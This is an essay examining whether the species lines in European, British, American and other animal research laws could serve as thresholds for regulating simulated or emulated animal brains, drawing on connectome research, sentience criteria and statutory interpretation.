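# Species lines in animal research law as thresholds for regulating brain emulation

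## What animal protection laws and brain emulations have in common

Animal research law limits what scientists may do to living animals, and the limits depend on the kind of animal. European Union law protects vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) in laboratories but not insects or worms. A species line is the boundary a statute draws between the kinds of animal it protects and those it does not. Neuroscientists have started to build computer models of whole animal brains, neuron by neuron, and some philosophers think that a good enough model could suffer. If they are right, someone will have to decide which models need oversight, and species lines are the closest existing guide.

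A researcher in Britain needs a licence to pinch a laboratory mouse's tail hard enough to hurt it, for example to test a painkiller, but not to pinch the tail of a simulated mouse. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, who used to run neural simulations, called the moral status of animal emulations uncertain in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his line that anyone who finds the real pinch cruel should see "the same cruel impulse" in the simulated one. Sandberg also told Live Science that while switching off his office computer one evening, he realised he was deleting a neural network and wondered whether he had killed something. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he was squashing underfoot, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about. He expects no agreement on whether software can suffer,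 and no easy way to prove it.

On most views, pinching a simulated mouse's tail matters morally only if it hurts. Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain or pleasure. Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, which can happen without any feeling. For example, a person's hand jerks back from a hot pan before they feel the burn, because the spinal cord controls that reflex without needing the brain. A programmer could give a simulated mouse a crude version of nociception in an afternoon by writing code that makes it pull away when the pressure on its tail passes a threshold. Hardly anyone would think that code was in pain. So we can conclude little from a simulated mouse's squeal until we know what produced it.

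### Simulation and emulation

Most attempts to model a whole brain start from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. Researchers made the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain by staining the brain with heavy metals, cutting it into very thin slices and photographing the slices under an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons from slice to slice, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting the tracing. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes the connectome as a large table of numbers, in which A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. Some versions add a plus or minus sign to show whether the connection excites or inhibits.

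A brain simulation is any computer model of a nervous system's activity, however simplified. A brain emulation is a brain simulation that reproduces all the functions of the original brain that matter for its behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, put the difference in symbols. Suppose a brain's state x changes from moment to moment by a rule f, which takes in the inputs I, and produces outputs O by a rule g:

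x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Under Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definitions, a computer model with rules F and G simulates the brain if the same inputs and starting state produce the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, apart from how the states are labelled, so that the same internal process produces the outputs. Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two copies diverge, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer test, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise.

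*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would have the memory or report that it was missing.

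By that measure, today's whole-brain models are simulations rather than emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues scored models of several species from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model did well on all ten, and some features were missing from every model. Progress since then has been quick. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues ran a fly model of 172,433 neurons that steers around obstacles towards smells without any training, though it lacks an electrical connection that real flies use in their escape jump. When videos of virtual flies playing computer games spread online in September 2026 and some viewers worried about torture, Mineault answered that "we have not uploaded flies".

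### Why the worm's wiring was not enough

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, is the clearest example of the gap between mapping a brain and emulating it. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. In 1986, after some 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published a nearly complete connectome, or wiring diagram, with about 5,000 chemical synapses. It has been available for decades, but it has not been enough to produce a working emulation of the worm's nervous system.

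OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, grew out of a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain, which the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted on 1 January 2010. By early 2011, he and the neuroscience student Stephen Larson had a team of volunteers and academics building an open-source worm. In 2014 they put an early version into a Lego robot, with a sonar sensor in place of touch on the nose and electric motors driven by the model's motor neurons. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, recalls the excitement that the robot stopped when something stimulated its nose and moved forward when something stimulated its food sensor, although nobody had programmed it to do anything in particular.

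The full worm simulation was never completed. David Dalrymple, who ran a parallel project at MIT, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. It was still open in 2025, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*. Lack of money was part of the reason, but a larger part was that the connectome leaves out information a simulation needs.

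The wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but little information about how strongly one drives the other, or how much input a neuron needs before it responds. For a long time, researchers could measure these things only by attaching electrodes to individual neurons, and a skilled experimenter can manage about three at once. A static map also lacks plasticity, the change in the strength of neural connections with experience, which learning depends on. Living worms learn to prefer smells they have met along with food and to avoid those that came with harm.

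Processes inside neurons and signals that travel outside synapses are also missing. Birch explains that a single neuron helps a worm steer towards a smell. One part of the neuron's long fibre tracks the sweep of the head, another tracks the strength of the smell, and the neuron combines the two internally. A model that treats each neuron as a single point cannot reproduce this. Neurons also release chemical messengers that drift to cells they have no synapse with. When researchers stimulated neurons in living worms and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues knew of no worm simulation that included these chemical messengers.

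Modellers can cover such gaps by searching for values that make the simulated worm behave properly. A team at Hiroshima University did so in 2004, and its virtual worm responded to a poke on the head. BAAIWorm, a much more detailed 2024 model, moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag, but it has only 136 neurons, and its builders could check only five of them against electrode recordings. OpenWorm's software is still used in work such as *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), which concerns running the worm's circuits on a brain-inspired chip.

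*The digital sphinx* (Brunton and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this kind of fitting can mislead. Brunton and colleagues wired a simulated worm connectome into a simulated fly's body. They fed signals from the body into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a separate artificial network to turn the worm's motor output into commands for six legs. The simulated animal walked very much like a fly, even though worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm brain just as well. They meant their work as a warning that lifelike behaviour can come from a model with no biological truth in it, and that warning applies to any attempt to judge a simulated animal by how it moves.

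### Candidates and priorities

In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), Jonathan Birch, the philosopher who led the 2021 London School of Economics review of sentience in cephalopods and decapods (the LSE review), proposes that policymakers classify a system as a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. A sentience candidate is a system whose sentience is a realistic possibility on the evidence, so precautions are due. The evidence must also be rich enough to show what might harm the system and what precautions would help. An investigation priority falls short of candidacy but should be studied further. Birch counts adult insects, fish and mice as candidates but *C. elegans* as an investigation priority, so even a perfect emulation of the worm would not, for him, be a candidate. Not everybody accepts that software could be a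 candidate at all. One reply to Birch, by Lori Marino, is titled *AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient*.

### Tripwires

A tripwire is a threshold fixed in advance that triggers a stated response when crossed, such as a review, a licence requirement or a halt. One reason to fix it early is Birch's point that the first sentient software, if it ever comes, will descend from programs that people rightly treated as tools, and that it will be very hard to see when this attitude becomes wrong. Another is that by then a laboratory may have put years of work and a great deal of money into an emulation, which would make it harder to agree on a rule.

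A threshold also needs a unit that an inspector can check. Neuron counts fit poorly with existing species lines. A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and an adult fly's brain about 140,000, so any limit low enough to cover the fish would also cover the fly, although European law protects fish and not flies. Computing power is a worse unit because it depends heavily on how much detail the modeller includes in each neuron. Estimates in Zanichelli and colleagues for a single mouse neuron range from 0.3 million to 4 million operations a second.

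Species is a more tempting threshold, because a team that has scanned a mouse brain knows that it was a mouse and will usually say so in the title of its paper. The likely order of research also helps. Birch expects success with the worm to lead to similar projects on fruit flies, zebrafish and mice, and Sandberg expects animals to be emulated before people. Starting with small animals is also physically easier. According to Asterisk, light microscopes can see only about 750 microns into living tissue, so researchers can watch a whole brain at work only in worms, flies and larval zebrafish. The law already classes each animal in this sequence as protected or unprotected, so a regulator could check when the planned research would reach a protected species.

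Species lines fit brain emulation less well than they seem to. Work on the fly has advanced while the worm remains unfinished, so the emulation of one animal can't be relied on as a warning that the next is coming. A species threshold also works only if a simulation has a species. Brunton and colleagues could truthfully label their walking chimera a worm or a fly, but an inspector would learn nothing useful about it from either label.

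### What could be borrowed

"Applying animal law" to brain emulations could mean borrowing the species line, the evidence behind it, or the procedure that starts when somebody crosses it. A regulator could borrow any of these without the others, and there is no reason to expect them all to transfer equally well.

Borrowing the line would mean a rule such as "emulating the brain of any vertebrate requires a licence". The rule is short and easy to check, but it assumes that a faithful copy deserves the original's protection. Birch accepts this as a precaution for emulations that reproduce the behaviour taken as evidence of sentience, while people who think software cannot feel reject it. The rule would also carry over any flaws the line has for animals. An article on MacSurfer predicted little worry about the legal status of a software worm or insect, since even strict laboratories face few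 restrictions on what they do to living invertebrates. Under the vertebrate rule, a company could emulate every synapse in a bee's brain without a licence, even though Birch considers bees sentience candidates.

The evidential standard is the set of tests scientists use to argue that a taxon (a named biological group, such as the decapods) belongs on the protected side of the line. The LSE review used eight anatomical, drug-response and behavioural criteria. A regulator could apply the same tests to a simulation, regardless of which animal it copies. This would cover systems that a species line cannot, such as the virtual creatures Birch imagines, which evolve inside a computer, copy no real animal and start to tend their wounds. But a test that is informative about a crab may be much less informative about a program, because a programmer can program wound-tending in directly.

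Of the parts of animal research law that could apply to brain emulations, the review procedure depends least on what people believe about software. In the UK and many other countries, researchers who want to experiment on a protected animal must first explain and justify the work to independent reviewers, who keep what they learn confidential. People who doubt that software can feel pain and people who want insects protected could both accept such a review, even if they disagreed about what should trigger it. Deciding what the reviewers would weigh is harder, because licensing developed for animals that live once, while an emulation can be paused, copied, deleted and restored from a backup. Sandberg suggested to Live Science that an emulation's makers could even leave out its pain system before switching it on, which researchers cannot do with ordinary mice.

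## Which animals the statutes cover, and whether their words could reach software

The main animal research laws of Europe and Britain each define the animals they protect in a few lines. These definitions differ, and not always for reasons to do with sentience. None of them mentions computers, and a simulated brain almost certainly falls outside them all, more because they are limited to "animals" than because of which species they list.

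### The definitions

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) sets the rules for animal research in the member states. Its species line, in Article 1(3), includes vertebrates and cephalopods. Recital 8, in the preamble giving the reasons for the law, specifies that vertebrates include cyclostomes, the jawless lampreys and hagfish. It justifies the inclusion of cephalopods by "scientific evidence of their ability to experience pain, suffering, distress and lasting harm". It gives no such reason for vertebrates, which European law had protected since 1986.

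Britain has three relevant definitions. The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, which controls research, uses the term "protected animal". At first this covered only vertebrates. In 1993 the government added one invertebrate species, the common octopus, but not the more abundant curled octopus. Since 2013 the Act has covered all cephalopods, to match the Directive.

The Animal Welfare Act 2006 deals with cruelty and neglect, mainly outside the laboratory. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, or Sentience Act, created an expert committee that reports on whether ministers have paid due regard to animal welfare when making policy. The Sentience Act does not directly protect any animal or require anyone to hold a licence.

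| Law | Animals covered | Power to add others |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 2010/63/EU, Article 1(3) | "live non-human vertebrate animals" and "live cephalopods" | None in the article |
| *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, section 1 | "any living vertebrate other than man" and "any living cephalopod" | Ministers may add "any description of invertebrates other than cephalopods" |
| *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, section 1 | "a vertebrate other than man" | Ministers may add "invertebrates of any description", given scientific evidence that they can feel pain or suffer |
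| Sentience Act 2022, section 5 | "any vertebrate other than homo sapiens", "any cephalopod mollusc" and "any decapod crustacean" | Ministers may add "invertebrates of any description" if both Houses of Parliament approve |

All three British Acts define a vertebrate as "any animal of the Sub-phylum Vertebrata of the Phylum Chordata". A phylum is one of the broadest divisions of the animal kingdom, and a sub-phylum is a division of a phylum. An invertebrate is "any animal not of that Sub-phylum". Every law in the table except the Sentience Act also leaves out some early stages of life.

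The Sentience Act applies only to the animals on its list, not to everything sentient, and for that reason the legal scholar Jowitt (2022), in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, calls its name misleading. Jowitt finds the absence of insects notable, but sees a practical reason to leave them out, since they might overwhelm the committee. An animal counts as sentient under the Act because it is on the list, so proof that bees or a program suffer would not bring either under the Act until somebody changed the list.

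### Disagreements within British law

The Animal Sentience Committee, which the Sentience Act created, compared the definitions of "animal" in ten British laws. Its opinion, *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*, signed in January 2026, shows how much an animal's legal status depends on what people are doing with it.

A lobster is an animal under the Sentience Act but not under the Acts on research and cruelty. A salmon is a protected animal in the laboratory, but the veterinary profession's regulator reads the Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 as not covering fish, so people with no veterinary qualification may diagnose a salmon's illnesses and implant tracking devices in it. The regulations on farmed animals also exclude fish. A honeybee is an animal for the purposes of veterinary medicines and zoo licensing, but not for research, cruelty or sentience.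 The Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 covers some spiders and scorpions, presumably because they can harm people.

The Animal Sentience Committee called these discrepancies "unjustifiable on scientific grounds". In its view, all sentient animals should have equivalent protection, whatever people use them for. It recommended that the laws on research, cruelty, farming and veterinary surgery adopt the Sentience Act's definition. If those laws referred to the Act instead of repeating its definition, a single amendment would update them all.

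This criticism is strongest where two laws both aim to prevent suffering but cover different animals, as with the lobster. It is weaker for the zoo and veterinary laws. Parliament could license insect houses without believing that insects feel pain, and a law about who may practise as a vet has to allow for who is available to treat farmed fish. The committee itself expects that adding fish to the veterinary law would require new exemptions for trained non-vets.

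A regulator who wanted to borrow "the species line" for brain emulations would therefore have to choose which one. Parliament passed both Acts, but an emulated crab would be protected under the line in the Sentience Act and unprotected under the line in the 1986 Act.

### The United States

American law is further from drawing a single line between covered and excluded species. The US Animal Welfare Act lists dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits, and lets the Secretary of Agriculture add other warm-blooded animals used in research. A 2002 amendment excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research.

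So under the Act a laboratory hamster is an animal but a laboratory mouse is not, for no obvious biological reason. The 2002 law ordered a report on what it would cost laboratories and breeders to give rats, mice and birds the same protection as other species, which suggests that cost had much to do with the exclusion. The exclusion isn't strictly a species line, since it applies to rats only if they were bred for research. The Secretary can add only warm-blooded animals, which rules out octopuses and zebrafish.

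Rats and mice get protection instead from the conditions attached to federal research money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, administers these conditions under the Public Health Service Policy. NIH's *Request for Information on Feasibility of Annual Reporting* (2026) quotes the policy's definition of an animal, which begins "any live, vertebrate animal used or intended for use in research". A company that pays for its own mouse experiments can fall outside both the policy and the Act.

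The policy still doesn't cover octopuses and squid, according to NIH's cephalopod page, though NIH expects institutions to follow the government's general principles on humane care. In September 2023, NIH proposed new guidance. According to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, it would require an institutional committee to approve any NIH-funded cephalopod experiment in advance, a requirement that doesn't exist for fruit flies or roundworms.

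The comment period closed that December, and three years later NIH still has not issued a final version. On 1 September 2026 Senators Cory Booker and Sheldon Whitehouse wrote to NIH's director to ask when it would appear. In their letter, published by Senator Booker's office (2026), they pointed out that Congress had encouraged NIH to widen the policy's definition of "animal" to include cephalopods. They also complained that the draft left out some of the protections vertebrates have, such as monitoring after a project's approval. In late November the advocacy writer Mike-DefendAnimals (2026) reported in *NIH Holds Off on Final Welfare Guidance for Laboratory Cephalopods* that NIH was holding off until new standards were ready, and that institutional review remained discretionary.

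In *UC Comments on NIH/OLAW's RFI on Proposed Guidance*, its response to the 2023 proposal, the University of California expressed concern about whether NIH's animal welfare office had the authority to extend rules written for vertebrates to cephalopods. This objection would apply with more force to software, because an octopus, unlike a computer program, is a live animal by anyone's account.

### Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand

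Norway only partly protects honeybees in research. Its general Animal Welfare Act, in the Norwegian Government's English text, covers vertebrates, decapods, squid, octopuses and honeybees. The more detailed 2015 regulation on animal research covers only live vertebrates, decapods and cephalopods, although the draft, Norecopa's *utkast til ny forskrift om bruk av dyr til vitenskapelige formål*, included honeybees.

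The University of Bergen's *Oppfriskningskurs Forsøk med Dyr*, a refresher course for people who experiment on animals, mistakenly lists honeybees among the animals the final regulation covers, even though it reprints the regulation. Section 13 of the general Act still requires approval for institutions that use animals in testing, which, read literally, includes bees.

Switzerland and New Zealand both protect decapods in research, and Swiss law also forbids transporting them on ice. These national differences would matter more for emulations than for crabs, because a team could escape a licence requirement by copying a file to another country, whereas moving a crab laboratory abroad is expensive.

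### Is an emulated mouse a "living vertebrate"?

Suppose a British laboratory scans a mouse's brain and runs a very good emulation of it. Under current law, the emulation would be a protected animal only if it were both living and a vertebrate.

The 1986 Act doesn't define life, but section 1(4) has a rule for when it ends. An animal continues to live "until the permanent cessation of circulation or the destruction of its brain". The rule applies only to an animal "continuing to live", and it offers no test for whether something was alive to begin with. A lawyer might argue that a brain emulation, which has no blood, goes on living for as long as its files survive, because a circulation that never started can't permanently cease, but the lawyer would first have to show that the emulation was alive.

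A better argument, that the emulation is the original mouse continuing in another form, conflicts with section 1(4). Under that section, an animal is no longer alive once its circulation has permanently stopped or its brain has been destroyed. Slicing up a brain to scan it, as researchers did for the fly connectome, destroys it in the ordinary sense of the word. Someone who thinks a mind is a pattern could reply that the scan preserved everything that mattered about the brain, so the brain was not really destroyed. Even then, the mouse would count as dead because its circulation has permanently stopped.

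The Directive has the same result. It applies to an animal until the animal is killed, rehomed or returned to a suitable habitat. It covers the early part of an emulation project because it protects animals bred specifically for scientific use of their organs or tissues, which would include a mouse bred for its brain. Once the mouse is dead, nothing in the Directive limits what the team does with the scan.

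Not every statute requires an animal to be alive. The US Animal Welfare Act applies to listed animals "live or dead", so it covers a dead dog. But a file describing a dog's brain is no more a dead dog than an X-ray of a dog is. The English text of Norway's Act doesn't include "live" in its list of animals, but the government interprets the list as meaning living ones in its commentary, reproduced in animallaw.info's *Norway Government Notes on 2010 Animal Welfare Act*.

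The word "vertebrate" is a harder obstacle to covering software than "living". In the British Acts it means an animal of a particular sub-phylum, not any creature with a backbone or a certain kind of mind. Biologists assign animals to such groups by ancestry, so hagfish belong even though they have barely any backbone, and a steel spine would not make a robot a vertebrate.

The definition uses ancestry. An emulated mouse resembles the mouse it was copied from because of scanning and programming, not reproduction, so a taxonomist has no more reason to put it in Vertebrata than to put an anatomical drawing there. People who believe that a faithful copy deserves the original's protection may think ancestry is a poor guide to who can suffer, and they may be right.

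### Adding software as an "invertebrate"

Ministers' powers to add invertebrates look more likely to cover an emulated mouse. An invertebrate is any animal outside the vertebrate sub-phylum, so an emulated mouse would be one if it is an animal but not a vertebrate. Classing a copy of a mouse with crabs would be strange, but that need not rule it out.

Whether the Acts could cover software then depends on the word "animal", which they leave undefined in the provisions that matter here. In the 2006 Act, "animal" means a vertebrate other than man everywhere "except subsections (4) and (5)". Subsection (4) sets the condition for adding new creatures, and subsection (5) defines "invertebrate". Without the exception, the definition of "invertebrate" would contradict itself, because every animal would have to be a vertebrate. The Sentience Act takes its meaning of "invertebrate" from the 2006 Act.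 The 1986 Act uses nearly the same words, and its opening section defines "protected animal" but not "animal".

A court would therefore start from ordinary English, in which "animal" means a living creature and not a simulation of one. The phrase "of any description" doesn't extend the law to simulations, because it widens the range of invertebrates a minister may choose from without changing what an invertebrate is.

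The broadest definition in the Animal Sentience Committee's comparison comes from the Zoo Licensing Act 1981. It includes several named classes of animal and "any other multicellular organism that is not a plant or a fungus". A brain emulation isn't an organism, and its simulated cells are numbers in a computer's memory. If this definition doesn't cover software, the narrower ones are unlikely to.

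If a court did accept software as an animal, ministers could use the power in the 2006 Act only if they were satisfied, on scientific evidence, that "animals of the kind concerned are capable of experiencing pain or suffering". This test is stricter than Birch's for a sentience candidate, which requires only a realistic possibility of sentience. Scientists disagree about whether software can feel at all, so a minister could easily accept that it might feel pain or suffering without being satisfied that it can. The powers in the 1986 Act and the Sentience Act have no such condition, so a minister could use them on weaker evidence.

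### The best case for including software

The strongest argument for reading these laws more broadly is based on their purpose. Legislators wanted to stop scientists from causing needless suffering, and they wrote "animal" because animals were the only things in laboratories, apart from people, that anyone thought could suffer. Recital 12 of the Directive requires people to treat animals "as sentient creatures". If an emulation suffers as a mouse does, the argument goes, excluding it because of the word "animal" defeats the law's purpose.

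British courts sometimes apply old words to new technology. In *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, considered whether a 1990 law on human embryos covered embryos made by cloning. The law defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and cloning involves no fertilisation. The judges decided that the law still applied, because Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos outside the body and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to make one. A lawyer could similarly argue that Parliament wrote animal research law for mice with bodies only because it knew of no other way for a mouse's mind to exist.

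Jowitt mentions a more startling example, a Californian court's decision that bees were fish.

Neither case gives much support for reading the statutes to cover software. A cloned embryo is a live human embryo made of cells, and only the method of making it was new, whereas an emulation is itself a new kind of thing. In the cloning judgment, Lord Bingham also remarked that a court couldn't read an Act about dogs as applying to cats. The Californian decision depended on a state law that defined "fish" to include invertebrates, and bees are invertebrates. The British Acts contain no definition that would make a program an animal. Breaking the 1986 Act is also a crime, and courts are reluctant to convict someone on a reading of the law that the person could not have foreseen.

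Another weakness of the argument from purpose is that these laws treat methods without animals as the solution. Under section 2A of the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, scientists must, wherever possible, use a scientifically satisfactory method "not entailing the use of protected animals". The Directive's final goal is the full replacement of live animals, and computer models are a standard example of a replacement. If an emulated mouse were a protected animal, using it instead of a real mouse would no longer count as replacement, and the law would discourage one of the alternatives it was meant to encourage.

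Once an emulation became good enough to answer a scientist's question, British law would require the scientist to use it instead of a mouse, but would not limit what the scientist did to it. People who think software cannot feel would say the law should work this way, but it would alarm people who think a faithful copy can suffer.

### What new legislation would have to change

A minister who tried to add brain emulations to the 1986 Act by order would probably lose in court. The power to add animals by order covers invertebrates, and a court can strike down an order that exceeds that power, even if Parliament has approved it. Britain would need a new Act of Parliament to cover emulations. The EU would need to amend the Directive, since Article 1 gives no one the power to add new kinds of animal.

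The smallest change would be to let ministers add "simulated nervous systems" to the list of protected animals, but the rest of the 1986 Act would fit them badly. Its threshold for regulating a procedure is the pain of a needle inserted in accordance with good veterinary practice, and its rules on early life refer to gestation and feeding. Parliament would also have to replace the rule about circulation with one about when a program is running, paused or deleted.

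A separate law would be cleaner, and it could still use the existing species lines. For example, it could require a licence to run "a simulation of the nervous system of any animal listed in section 5 of the Sentience Act". That wording doesn't call the simulation an animal, so it avoids the argument over what the word means. It would also keep up with the science on animals, because adding insects to the Sentience Act would automatically extend the licence requirement to simulated insects. The drafters would still have to decide how accurate a model must be before it counts as a simulation of a mouse, and the animal statutes contain no test for this because they deal with living animals.

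## How sentience evidence was used to set the lines

The animal statutes list kinds of animal and contain no test for sentience. Scientific reviews helped legislators choose which invertebrates to list. A British working party wrote seven criteria in 1991, a European panel applied them in 2005, and the LSE review revised them into eight in 2021. The statutes don't always follow the reviews. The EU protects squid in laboratories but not crabs, although the evidence for crabs is now at least as good.

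### The 1991 criteria

Almost every animal reacts to harm, so a reaction is poor evidence of pain. Smith (1991), in *A Question of Pain in Invertebrates*, gave the example of *Paramecium*, a single cell with no nervous system, which tries to escape when poked with a fine needle. Mammals that have lost their cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, still make complicated movements in response to injury, apparently without being conscious. Smith therefore looked for behaviour that outlasts a reflex, such as limping or guarding a wound, and for a nervous system complex enough to produce experience.

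The evidence for pain in insects was weak on both counts. A locust will keep feeding while a mantis eats it, and an insect with a crushed foot puts the foot down as hard as before. The evidence was stronger for octopuses, which have large brains, learn readily and seem to be lastingly affected by repeated shocks. In one set of experiments, blinded octopuses that had received many shocks in training withdrew into a tangle of arms and shied away from contact. Researchers had also described a nerve pathway into the highest centre of the octopus brain. They generally assumed that the pathway carried pain, although one of them, Martin Wells, admitted that it might carry pleasure. Smith concluded that pain was more likely in cephalopods than in simpler invertebrates. The article did not examine decapods.

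In the same year Smith and Kenneth Boyd published the seven criteria, the work of a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, which is the LSE review, reprint the list. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

1. The animal has receptors for noxious (harmful) stimuli in useful places on or in its body, with nerve connections to the lower parts of its central nervous system.
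2. It has higher brain centres, especially a structure comparable to the human cerebral cortex.
3. Nerve pathways connect the receptors to those higher centres.
4. Its central nervous system has receptors for opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine.
5. Painkillers change its response to stimuli that would hurt a person.
6. It responds to such stimuli much as a person would, by avoiding or limiting damage to its body.
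7. Its response persists, it is unwilling to go through the procedure again, and it can learn to associate harmless events with painful ones.

### The octopus gets the benefit of the doubt

In 1993, the government made the common octopus the first invertebrate protected under the 1986 Act, although no one claimed to have shown that it felt pain. Birch and colleagues recount that, in 1992, the chairman of the committee that advised ministers on the Act wrote that the evidence was insufficient "to conclude with any certainty that cephalopods can experience pain and suffering". The chairman still wanted to give the common octopus the benefit of the doubt.

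In that decision, the government set a low standard of proof but protected only the common octopus, the species that much of Smith's cited evidence came from.

The Animal Procedures Committee told a House of Lords inquiry that all animal protection law relies to some extent on giving animals the benefit of the doubt. It thought the hard question was how far to take this principle, because protecting an animal that cannot suffer wastes money, while leaving out one that can suffer causes avoidable harm.

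### The European panel and the missing crabs

In 2005 the animal welfare panel of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which gives the EU independent scientific advice, applied Smith and Boyd's criteria to laboratory animals. EFSA announced that the panel's recommendations included better welfare for certain invertebrates. According to *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* (Passantino, Elwood and Coluccio, 2021), the panel advised the EU to protect decapods.

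The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, followed this advice at first. It said that several measures in the new directive were based on the panel's recommendations, in reasons reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2008)543* (2008). *Proposed revised European directive on the protection of animals* summarises the draft, which covered cyclostomes, cephalopods and decapods.

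The list then shrank. The agriculture committee, in a report to the European Parliament (2009), proposed limiting the decapods to true crabs and the group that contains lobsters and crayfish. It argued that EFSA's panel had attributed "a pain system" and "considerable learning ability" only to the large, walking decapods. It also wanted to remove cyclostomes because of the "huge bureaucratic impact" of counting them. An amendment by the MEP Dominique Vlasto, in Parltrack's *24 Amendments of Dominique VLASTO related to 2008/0211(COD)*, would apparently have left only cephalopods.

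The final text kept cephalopods as the only invertebrates it covered. The Commission first rejected this narrower scope, then accepted it "in the spirit of overall compromise", according to the legislative record on Parltrack, a website that follows EU lawmaking.

Passantino and colleagues give a more scientific explanation, that critics had refuted the claim that the panel's decapod studies were conclusive. Both explanations may be partly right, since disputed studies are easier to dismiss for people who want less paperwork. But science alone doesn't explain the result. The agriculture committee wanted cuts but still read the panel's report as supporting protection for crabs and lobsters, and the final Directive left those out too.

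The Commission's draft referred to evidence of the "potential ability" of the listed invertebrates to experience pain and suffering. The Directive also dropped the word "potential", so its preamble treats this ability as established for cephalopods, although British advisers had called it uncertain in 1992.

The Animal Procedures Committee had favoured regulating cephalopods and decapods if they were to get the benefit of the doubt. But it noted that, besides adding paperwork, regulation could discourage laboratories from using invertebrates in place of fish and mammals in environmental safety tests. It also pointed out that if an animal can suffer, it is debatable whether using it counts as an alternative.

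### What researchers learned about crabs afterwards

Experiments published after the panel's report have strengthened the case for decapods. Passantino and colleagues describe several, many by their co-author, the biologist Robert Elwood. In one set, researchers gave small electric shocks to hermit crabs inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to abandon a poor shell than a good one, and less likely to come out if the water smelled of a predator. If leaving the shell were a simple reflex, neither shell quality nor the smell should have made a difference.

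Glass prawns groomed and rubbed the antenna that researchers had brushed with acid or alkali. They did this far less if the antenna had first been numbed with a local anaesthetic. Shore crabs that were shocked in one of two dark shelters began to switch to the other after this had happened twice.

Experiments with painkillers have been harder to interpret. Early studies found that morphine made crabs respond less to electric shocks, which looked like pain relief. Elwood and a colleague then gave morphine to shore crabs and watched whether they entered a dark shelter, where some of them would be shocked. If morphine dulled pain, the drugged crabs should have tolerated the shock and entered more often than undrugged ones. Instead they went limp and entered less often, whether or not there was a shock, so the drug had probably just made them unresponsive.

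Elwood also agrees with the sceptics that a nociceptive reflex does not demonstrate pain. The argument for decapods depends on behaviour that a reflex cannot explain.

### The eight criteria

In 2021, when Britain was preparing its Sentience Act, the environment department, Defra, wanted to know whether to include cephalopods and decapods. Birch and colleagues reviewed over 300 studies for the department. They kept much of Smith and Boyd's list but thought some criteria were too narrow and others too easy to satisfy. A test for opioid receptors, for example, could miss an invertebrate that controls pain with other chemicals. An animal might also avoid a second shock only because the first had made it generally more sensitive. This effect, called sensitisation, occurs even in jellyfish, which have no central nervous system.

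Their eight criteria are:

1. **Nociceptors.** The animal has receptors sensitive to noxious stimuli.
2. **Integrative brain regions.** Parts of its brain can combine information from different senses.
3. **Connections.** Nerve pathways link the nociceptors to those regions.
4. **Drug and chemical effects.** Its own neurotransmitters, or drugs such as painkillers and anti-anxiety medicines, change its response to noxious stimuli in the way one would expect if they were changing an experience of pain or distress.
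5. **Trade-offs.** It weighs a threat against a possible reward, flexibly enough to suggest that its brain compares the two on a common scale.
6. **Flexible self-protection.** It tends, guards or rubs an injury in a way that probably requires it to represent where on its body the injury is.
7. **Associative learning.** It learns to link noxious stimuli with neutral ones, or learns new ways to avoid them. Sensitisation does not count, and neither does habituation, which means getting used to a stimulus.
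8. **Valuing pain relief.** When injured, it learns to give itself a painkiller or anaesthetic, prefers a place where it can get one, or puts getting one ahead of other needs such as food.

The first four criteria concern the nervous system, although the fourth usually needs behavioural evidence as well, and the last four concern behaviour. No criterion is meant to settle the matter by itself, and some carry more weight than others. Birch and colleagues consider the eighth particularly compelling. A severed octopus arm still jerks away from a pinch, which is evidence of nociceptors but does not show that the arm is suffering. A more informative experiment provides evidence for the third criterion. A researcher injected acid into the arms of pygmy octopuses and recorded continuing activity in the nerves between arm and brain. The activity stopped when the animals received a local anaesthetic.

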